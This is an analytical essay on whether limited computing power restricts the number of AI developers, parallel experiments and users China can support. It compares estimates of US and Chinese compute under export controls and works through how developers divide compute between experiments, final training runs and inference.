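# Does a shortage of computing power limit how many AI developers, training runs and users a country can support?

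## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Compute means both the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips carry out. Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of American developers' compute, or perhaps a sixth on more generous estimates, yet their best models trail the best American ones by months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lag at two to three months, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the United States led by six to nine months and had about seven times as much compute.

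If compute matters as much as AI companies' spending on it suggests, the lag should be longer. Lennart Heim's explanation, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), is that a country with few chips can still produce an excellent model but cannot support as many leading companies, train as many models at once or serve as many users.

### What developers use compute for

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To produce a word, a computer does a long series of multiplications and additions with those numbers. To train the model, it does the same over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Developers wire thousands of these chips together to work on a single model.

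Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguished two senses of "compute". One is the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes, counted in FLOP. The other is hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Barnett estimated that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at its full rating would perform that many operations in about eleven hours, though in practice chips run well below their rating.

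A national stock of chips is a capacity in this second sense. It provides a fixed number of operations each month, which developers have to divide among three main uses. Experiments are trial runs, most of them small, in which researchers test methods and data. The final training run is the single large computation that produces a model for release. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do work, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Heim pointed out that even in the United States, companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training their frontier models.

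The United States restricts chip sales to China on national security grounds. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the aim as constraining the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes it more narrowly as slowing Chinese advances in AI. Some American developers support the policy, including Anthropic, which competes with the companies it holds back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to enable repression on an unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power among nations. The government introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024, but the ban has never been total. According to the Hudson Institute, the administration blocked the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April 2025. It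 later decided to allow sales of the H200, which Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected to ease the Chinese shortage in the short term. The most recent change restricts renting. Since 19 November 2026, a licence has been required for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

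### Heim's argument

Heim led the compute team at a policy centre of RAND, an American research institute. The newsletter ChinaTalk published his essay on 29 April 2025, and RAND republished it on 2 May as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, and he worried that officials in Washington would then conclude that the controls had failed. He thought they would be judging the controls by the wrong evidence, because controls can hardly affect an individual training run but can affect a whole ecosystem.

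He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but it cannot build many units or reach many markets, and older machinery makes each unit cost more. A rival with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over a much larger output and has spare lines to try out new products.

A chart in the RAND version shows the United States with 77 per cent of total compute and China with 12 per cent. That is a ratio of a little over six, although the text gives it as roughly ten. Both countries divide their compute among research, training and deployment. Twelve per cent is ample for one project that a company or government prioritises, but in Heim's account it limits how many companies can be at the frontier, how many models they can train simultaneously, and at what scale they can deploy them.

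All of this depends on a single training run continuing to need only a small share of the country's chips, which Heim did not assume. Developers trained on two chips in 2012 and on clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. He estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, with more electricity and harder engineering. If clusters keep growing, the shortage could eventually limit the flagship training run too.

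The factory comparison fits inference well, since every answer uses some computation, much as every car takes time on the line. It fits experiments fairly well. It fits the number of companies less well, because a finished model, unlike a finished car, can be copied for free. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters its developer has published, and build on it. Compute limits the number of companies only if each needs some minimum amount of its own, and that minimum is a large share of what the country has. Every country has some ceiling of this kind, so the claim is interesting only if the ceiling is low enough to keep out companies that would otherwise exist.

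### The case against

Critics reply that the minimum keeps falling. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, September 2026) cites Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who said that a shortage of compute had led Chinese labs to look for simpler ways to calculate attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of a text to all the others. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, and Burke said the labs had found ways to cut the complexity of the calculation by an order of magnitude.

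There is also some evidence that researchers can invent such methods without many chips. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each from the original papers. By these estimates, researchers with no more than eight H100s could have developed about half of them. Barnett concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms in rival states. But the estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing a method at scale, where a large stock of chips would help most. They are therefore better evidence that a small laboratory can have a good idea than that it can find out which of its ideas are good.

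Developers can also benefit from compute that somebody else paid for by training their models on the outputs of more capable ones, a practice known as distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale; China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, as Osmonbekov reported.

Critics think the claim is wrong about the number of companies, because they say China has more makers of capable models than the United States. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, describes a growing group of Chinese developers whose work matches DeepSeek's advances. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the provider's own service, and describes the field of open-weight developers as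 far more crowded. Chinese companies are prominent among the open-weight developers. If a shortage of compute reduced the number of developers, one would not expect the more crowded field to be the one where Chinese companies are prominent.

### Breadth as three quantities

Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Breadth here means the number of capable developers, the number of training runs and experiments under way at once, and the scale of deployment. A shortage could reduce one of these without affecting the others.

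Whether a compute shortage limits the number of developers depends on how capable a company must be to count as one. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is level with the most capable models of the time. A near-frontier developer is one whose best model trails those by months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capability, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the most capable closed models by four months on average since January 2026, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If only frontier developers count, a country whose best model is several months behind has none, and Heim's first limit holds without any evidence about compute. Counting near-frontier developers gives a fairer test. Evidence for the claim would be that China has few such companies, that they hold most of the country's chips, and that companies with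 less compute drop out or stop training large models. A dozen companies keeping pace with small chip stocks of their own would be strong evidence against it. That evidence would be weaker if most of them had adapted or distilled somebody else's model, since they would then depend on compute that isn't counted as theirs.

Training runs and experiments are the hardest to observe, because companies seldom publish how many they have going. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as researchers saying that they queue for chips, companies postponing large runs, and the interval between one model and the next. If queues and delays shortened when new chips arrived, that would support the claim. Evidence against it would be a Chinese developer testing as many ideas at full scale as an American one with several times the hardware. A steady flow of good releases is weaker evidence against it,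 since a company can keep its release dates by dropping its riskier experiments. Having less compute also slows research by less than the hardware ratio suggests. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5), because researchers cannot do all of their work in parallel.

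A chip shortage is easier to observe in deployment, because a developer that lacks chips for inference has to ration them through usage caps, slower answers, higher prices or a halt to new subscriptions. Rationing when demand is strong supports the claim, and a Chinese company that served hundreds of millions of heavy users without rationing would be a serious counterexample. A model's popularity alone proves little. Asia Society notes that Chinese models were among the most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. But a company outside China can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own chips, without using any of China's supply.

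### Comparison and cause

The claim is that China has fewer AI developers, runs fewer experiments and deploys AI less than it would have with more chips. Nobody can observe that alternative directly. Finding that China has less of these things than the United States would not establish the claim, because the two countries also differ in wealth, investment, market size and much else.

A country can be short of compute without anyone refusing to sell it chips, as Europe shows. The controls aimed at China do not apply to the European Union. Yet Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated in *The Compute Coalition* that the Union hosted less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, while the United States hosted around 75 per cent. They put much weight on delay, noting that a large data centre takes about 42 months from approval to operation in Germany and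 24 in the United States.

China's shortage of computing power has several causes. Kyle Chan, in testimony that Brookings published in April 2026, attributed the shortage at Chinese laboratories to export controls and limited capital. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by the think tank IFP, said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He was speaking for one firm, which is unusual in having grown out of a hedge fund.

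Arguments about export controls tend not to separate the controls' effect on how much compute a country has from the effect of that compute on how many AI developers, training runs and users the country can support. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, addresses the first effect by modelling the ratio of American to Chinese compute under different policies. If China's own chip production grows slowly, the United States would have 5 times as much compute as China in 2030 under a permissive American policy and 17 times as much under a strict one. If Chinese production grows fast, the ratios are 3 and 5. The effect of the controls therefore depends a good deal on how fast Chinese chip production grows. These ratios do not show how many fewer developers or users China would have if the United States had 17 times as much compute.

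For the second step, researchers can compare activity before and after a change in the rules. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, using data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate at which developers copied a language-model project to work on it rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China, and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. If the controls caused this, scarcity may have brought more people into the field, the opposite of what one would expect from Heim's first limit. However, Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and the Chinese government was promoting open-source software well before the chip controls. Copying a project is also very different from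 training a near-frontier model.

The same caution applies to a common argument from critics, made by Asia Society among others, that the performance gap shrank from more than a year to two or three months while Washington was tightening the rules. The gap might have shrunk faster, or closed, without the rules.

Better evidence would come from a developer that suddenly gained or lost compute while its staff, funding and competitors stayed the same. Changes in export rules are the most likely source of such cases, but companies often anticipate them. News of the December 2024 restrictions leaked that July, and according to Heim, Chinese firms used the time to stockpile several years' supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

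## How much compute developers in each country can use

Published estimates of the American advantage over China in compute range from about 6 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Companies keep most of their purchases private, so all of these figures are estimates, but much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

### Location, ownership and access

Researchers can count the chips in a country's data centres, whoever owns them, or the chips that its companies own, wherever those chips are. They can also count accessible compute, which is everything the country's developers can use, whether they own or rent it, at home or abroad.

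Different ways of counting can assign the same chips to different countries. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, made a deal to use chips in a Norwegian data centre run by Nscale, a British company. Counting by location assigns these chips to Norway and counting by ownership assigns them to Britain, but a Chinese company uses them.

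Ownership is the easiest of these to estimate because chipmakers report their sales, but it is a poor guide to how much compute an individual developer can use. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. They rent them from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the company that rents them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes newer estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, but all five are American.

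Accessible compute is the right measure for estimating how many developers and training runs a country can support. Location still matters because a foreign government can cut off access to chips rented abroad more easily than access to chips already in China.

All three counts need a common unit because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Researchers convert a chip by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the number Nvidia's H100 can perform. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored with few digits, which is faster and usually accurate enough for AI. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. B300-equivalents are calculated the same way, using Nvidia's newer B300 instead of the H100.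 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the closely related B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so one B300-equivalent is roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents.

### Estimates of the American advantage

In December 2026 IFP (the Institute for Progress) published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* by Konstantin Pilz and Khan. They projected that at the end of 2026 the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China when counted by where the compute is located, and 8.1 times as much when counted by who uses it. For the average of the top five developers in each country, the ratio was 10 to 1, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 to 18. Measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read stored data, the advantage was smaller, at 6.2 to 1.

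Renting explains most of the difference between 11 and 8.1. Suppose China hosts one unit of compute and the United States 11, and Chinese companies rent a third of what they use from abroad, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate. They then use 1.5 units in total. If American companies used only the 11 units at home, the ratio would be 7.3 to 1. The ratio would be a little higher if American companies also used data centres abroad, as many do.

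Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, and their case is stronger if China gains a lot of compute by renting it. But their national ratios are close to the 9 to 1 that Parrack used in October to argue that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down. Their estimates differ much more for individual laboratories. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 for a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart is well below the bottom of Pilz and Khan's interval. Both could be right if China's largest developer has far more compute than the average of its top five.

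China appears to have much less compute when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total.

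Epoch's Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and foreign rentals, and it covers no Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. ChinaTalk tried to count everything and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of chips | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
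| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The two estimates differ because ChinaTalk counts more sources of computing power. Legal imports and Huawei's chips, the sources that Epoch counts, come to about 1.16 million in ChinaTalk's figures, or just under 6 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Adding smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese manufacturers brings the share to about 9 per cent, and adding remote access brings it to 14 per cent. The estimates agree on the first 6 per cent, as expected, since ChinaTalk took many of those numbers from Epoch.

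Heim's older split, 77 per cent for the United States and 12 per cent for China, or about 6 to 1, falls within this range. It dates from spring 2025, before American companies made some very large purchases and while Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, so one would expect a smaller gap than in later estimates. Epoch's ownership data give a ratio of 14 to 1, but much of the difference comes from what Epoch leaves out, so the two ratios do not show that the American advantage more than doubled in a year.

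ChinaTalk also estimated the total from how Chinese companies use their chips, and again got 2.8 million. This is weaker confirmation than the matching figures suggest, because the result depends on an assumption about how much of their fleet the companies use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in its instalment on demand, found that training and serving China's models required at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, including a training cluster of about 128,000. It reached 2.8 million by assuming that companies use only 20 per cent of their fleet at any time. If they used 40 per cent, the same method would give 1.4 million.

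China's official figure for its AI compute is equivalent to twice as many H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic rather than 8-bit. A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a government speech that gave the total as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). An H100 can perform about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the total is about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit and 0.8 million if the speaker meant 8-bit. The higher number would be close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

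### Licensed imports

Much of China's legally imported stock consists of chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the American export rules at the time. After the controls of October 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips but nearly the same arithmetic performance as the chips they were based on. When the American government restricted these chips too a year later, Nvidia introduced the H20, which has only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic performance but high memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

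The H200 is a much stronger chip, and the United States began to allow its sale to China in January 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a notice from the bureau that runs the controls, said officials would review applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that the conditions included independent testing of the chips in the United States and a requirement that Chinese buyers screen their own customers.

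In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. The company then stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume.

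The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers of H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government restricted imports because it wants the country to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne cited a Reuters report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong awaiting the Chinese government's approval. An H200 is rated for about as many operations per second as an H100, so by ChinaTalk's estimate, the stored chips would increase the compute inside China by about a third.

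The easing that Tang and Tran expected had therefore mostly not happened by November. Export controls also do not explain the whole shortage, since the obstacle for these 600,000 chips was a Chinese decision. However, Beijing might have had less reason to favour domestic chips if American supply had been dependable.

### Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and nearly all of its production seems to stay in the country. Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, it reaches only 6 per cent.

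The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right next to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. Huawei gets around the shortage partly by making half of its 2026 output a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory. Another 430,000 chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and about 80,000 more also depend on smuggled memory. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips.

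Epoch expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, even though Chinese memory production is growing fast. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it would also get nearly 3 times as much compute from each gigabyte in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028, which would make its total output in 2028 about 100 times Huawei's.

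IFP's estimate for 2026 is lower than Epoch's, though both put Huawei far behind the United States. The Hudson Institute cites IFP's estimate as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's range converts to about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of it is less than half of Epoch's figure. The gap may reflect different assumptions about stockpiled parts and slower memory, which strongly affect Epoch's total.

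Neither percentage is the ratio between the amounts of compute that developers in the two countries can use. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and American developers also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. Chinese developers can also use older chips, imported chips and rented compute. A country's stock of chips also changes more slowly than its annual production, so a weak year for Huawei would take time to affect how much compute Chinese developers can use.

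### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary more than those of legal imports or Chinese production. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the think tank CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips, which had a 90 per cent range of about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it simulated many combinations of plausible assumptions and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate is not very firm, since it rose 30 per cent, from 240,000, after news broke of one alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

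The most recent estimate is much higher than ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 for all smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it. So 1.5 gigawatts would be enough for about two million H100s if it refers to the chips alone, or about one million if it refers to whole data centres. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher.

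Nanos and colleagues based part of their case on trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan records. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may legally sell to China. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. This is good evidence of a large trade, but weaker evidence for the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which also rests on private data that the analysts' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers.

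Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their ratings suggest. Nvidia does not service them, which makes a large cluster harder to keep running.

### Renting abroad

Remote access is the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate, at 36 per cent of the total. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies have arranged for large data centres with chips they could not legally import. The largest single item is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies could also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

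King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute. This is close to ChinaTalk's figures, in which remote access adds 56 per cent to the compute inside China. But cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers, and all four large American providers declined to tell ChinaTalk. Much of this renting has required an American licence since November 2026, so estimates from earlier in the year may now be too high.

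Chinese developers could probably use rented chips for large training runs despite the delay in sending data over long distances, which was ChinaTalk's reason for doubting it. In a training run, the chips exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send the training data and collect the results. A reader made the same point and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Developers could still train models under those restrictions, but with less choice of data.

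### What rated throughput leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic under ideal conditions. In practice, a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips.

Memory speed matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word. If those parameters take up 40 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can go through them at most 100 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Developers can use each reading to answer many users at once, but memory speed often remains the limit. When the model reads a user's question, the chip can process many words together, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with slower memory is designed for that part of the work.

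China's chips compare considerably better on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 can do almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the best Ascend 950, but it reads memory only twice as fast. If the Ascend costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, they offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The H20, of which China has about 1.5 million, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving users. This is why Pilz and Khan's ratio falls to 6.2 to 1 when they measure memory bandwidth.

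Links between chips matter most for training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72. But the connections have been slower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described a Chinese network with less than half the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's equivalent, and poorer support in standard programming tools.

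Software also widens the gap. Programmers have used and improved Nvidia's CUDA for many years, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, is far less mature. Developers who use CANN are likely to get a smaller share of a chip's rated performance, so Epoch thinks that H100-equivalents overstate the performance of Huawei's chips in practice.

Even among Nvidia's own chips, the advantage of a newer chip depends on the task. IFP found that, at equal cost, the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, performs nearly the same as the H200 for many kinds of inference. Blackwell delivers up to 5 times the H200's performance for the inference that suits it best, and about 1.5 times for training. A Chinese company with enough H200s could therefore build a training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50 per cent more money.

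## Why one strong model survives a shortage while parallel experiments suffer

A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute does not have to shrink everything it does by a factor of ten. Its compute over any period goes to three uses:

total compute = experiments + final training runs + inference

A developer short of computing power can maintain one use of it in full by cutting the others. The final training run is the easiest to protect because it usually takes a small part of the developer's total.

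### How developers divide their compute

Companies rarely publish how their spending on research compute divides between final training runs and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which had disclosed their total spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The experiments include trial runs of all sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never released.

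Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each released model. They divided that number by the operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Experiments per dollar of final runs |
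|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. All the shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a long training run.

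*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports direct measurements from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Final runs for Olmo 3, its family of open models, took 17.8 per cent of 8.34 million chip-hours, and experiments and failed runs took the rest. That final-run share is within the range for the three companies, although the largest Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion parameters.

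The final run's share of a developer's compute is even smaller when inference is included. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) is a Chinese version of a report by Azhar and Petrovic on visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. According to the report, more than half of China's compute serves users. If a Chinese developer used half its compute for inference and divided the rest as Z.ai or MiniMax did, final runs would take about 6 to 11 per cent of the total.

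### One training run on a small stock of chips

Suppose a small developer has 35,000 B300-equivalents and a large one has 1.8 million. Assume that a B300 can perform 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and that a training run achieves 35 per cent of that. (Counting a B300 as 2.5 H100s would give a slightly higher rating, 5 × 10¹⁵.) If the small developer uses all its chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run amounts to

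35,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about a hundred times the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, the model that shook American stock markets in early 2025. The 35 per cent is optimistic, because it is the top of the 15 to 35 per cent range that Denain and Wu assumed for this kind of training on Nvidia's H800. At 15 per cent, the run would come to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

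The large developer could do the same run with 2 per cent of its chips. This comparison is extreme, because the large developer has 51 times as many chips as the other. If the ratio were 10 to 1, as Pilz and Khan estimated for the average top-five developer, the Chinese company would have 180,000 B300-equivalents and the run would use 19 per cent of them. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, the run would use 7 per cent.

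The small developer can build its flagship model too, but for three months it can run no experiments and serve no users. It could instead train the model on a third of its chips, which would leave the rest free but take 270 days and delay the model by six months. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing, so the developer could not slow the run much further.

However it schedules the final run, the developer uses a quarter of its year's compute on it. If serving users takes half the year's compute, only a quarter is left for experiments, the same amount as for the final run. By comparison, MiniMax spent $3.40 on experiments for each dollar it spent on final runs, and OpenAI spent $9.40. The size of the final run depends on how good rivals' models are, and user demand determines most of the compute needed for inference, so experiments get what remains.

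### What the experiments are for

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage needs its own experiments. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In later stages, it learns to follow instructions and to reason. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program checks the answers. The training then strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

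Morrison and colleagues found that experiments for Olmo 3 took 68.5 per cent of the compute for pretraining, 91 to 93 per cent of the compute for reinforcement learning, and 97.5 per cent of the compute for the stage where the developers chose a mixture of specially selected data. The final pretraining run is large compared with the trials before it, whereas the later stages have small final runs and the team tried many versions before settling on one. An earlier series of models with a simpler training process used only about half its compute for development.

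Much of this work is tuning settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters after each batch of text, how much computer code to include in the data, and how to reward a partly correct answer. Nobody can calculate the best settings in advance, so researchers have to test them. Trials of reinforcement learning take especially large amounts of computing time because the model has to write out its answers before anyone can score them. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer on average, and the chips that adjusted the parameters spent about three quarters of the time waiting for those answers.

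Other experiments test whether a method that works on a small model still works on a large one. An influential mistake shows why this matters. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI studied how developers should divide additional compute between a larger model and more text, and recommended putting most of it into the larger model. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the first experiments. At that size, the two approaches perform about equally well. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that at the scale of 2023's leading models, the later approach needs 3.7 times less compute.

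Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, by training models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A laboratory with only enough compute for the smaller test would therefore have underestimated the transformer, but it would hardly have rejected a method that cut compute by a factor of about eight. A method that helped only at large scale would be a bigger problem, because a developer with few chips might never discover that it worked. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not identify such a method in their experiments.

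### The cost of running fewer trials

A shortage of chips slows some kinds of research much more than others. Suppose each trial takes two weeks, and one developer can run 20 at a time while another can run two. A safe idea has a 50 per cent chance of working and a risky one has a 5 per cent chance. On average, the larger developer will take two weeks to find a safe idea that works, and the smaller one just under three. To find a risky idea that works, the larger developer will need about three weeks and the smaller one about twenty.

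These numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference applies generally. Running many trials at once adds little when the first or second is likely to succeed, but it helps a lot when most will fail. A research manager who can run only two trials and needs an improvement for the next model will therefore tend to choose safe ideas.

Epoch AI argues that a shortage of compute also gives a company more reason to try radical methods that could save a lot of it, whereas a company with an enormous training run loses more if an untested method fails. A shortage makes it harder to test many risky ideas, but it may make a developer more willing to use one in its final run. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way of compressing the data that a model keeps in memory during attention and built its flagship models around it. But Epoch AI points out that many of the most important innovations, including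 modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

Extra chips help less when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, distinguishes serial from parallel compute for this reason. More time on the same chips allows more rounds of learning, while more chips allow more experiments in each round. This is why Parrack estimates that research slows by less than the hardware ratio suggests. This reasoning doesn't hold for trials too large for a developer's spare chips. A trial that needs 10,000 chips for two weeks takes ten weeks on 2,000, so the developer completes fewer rounds and runs fewer trials in each.

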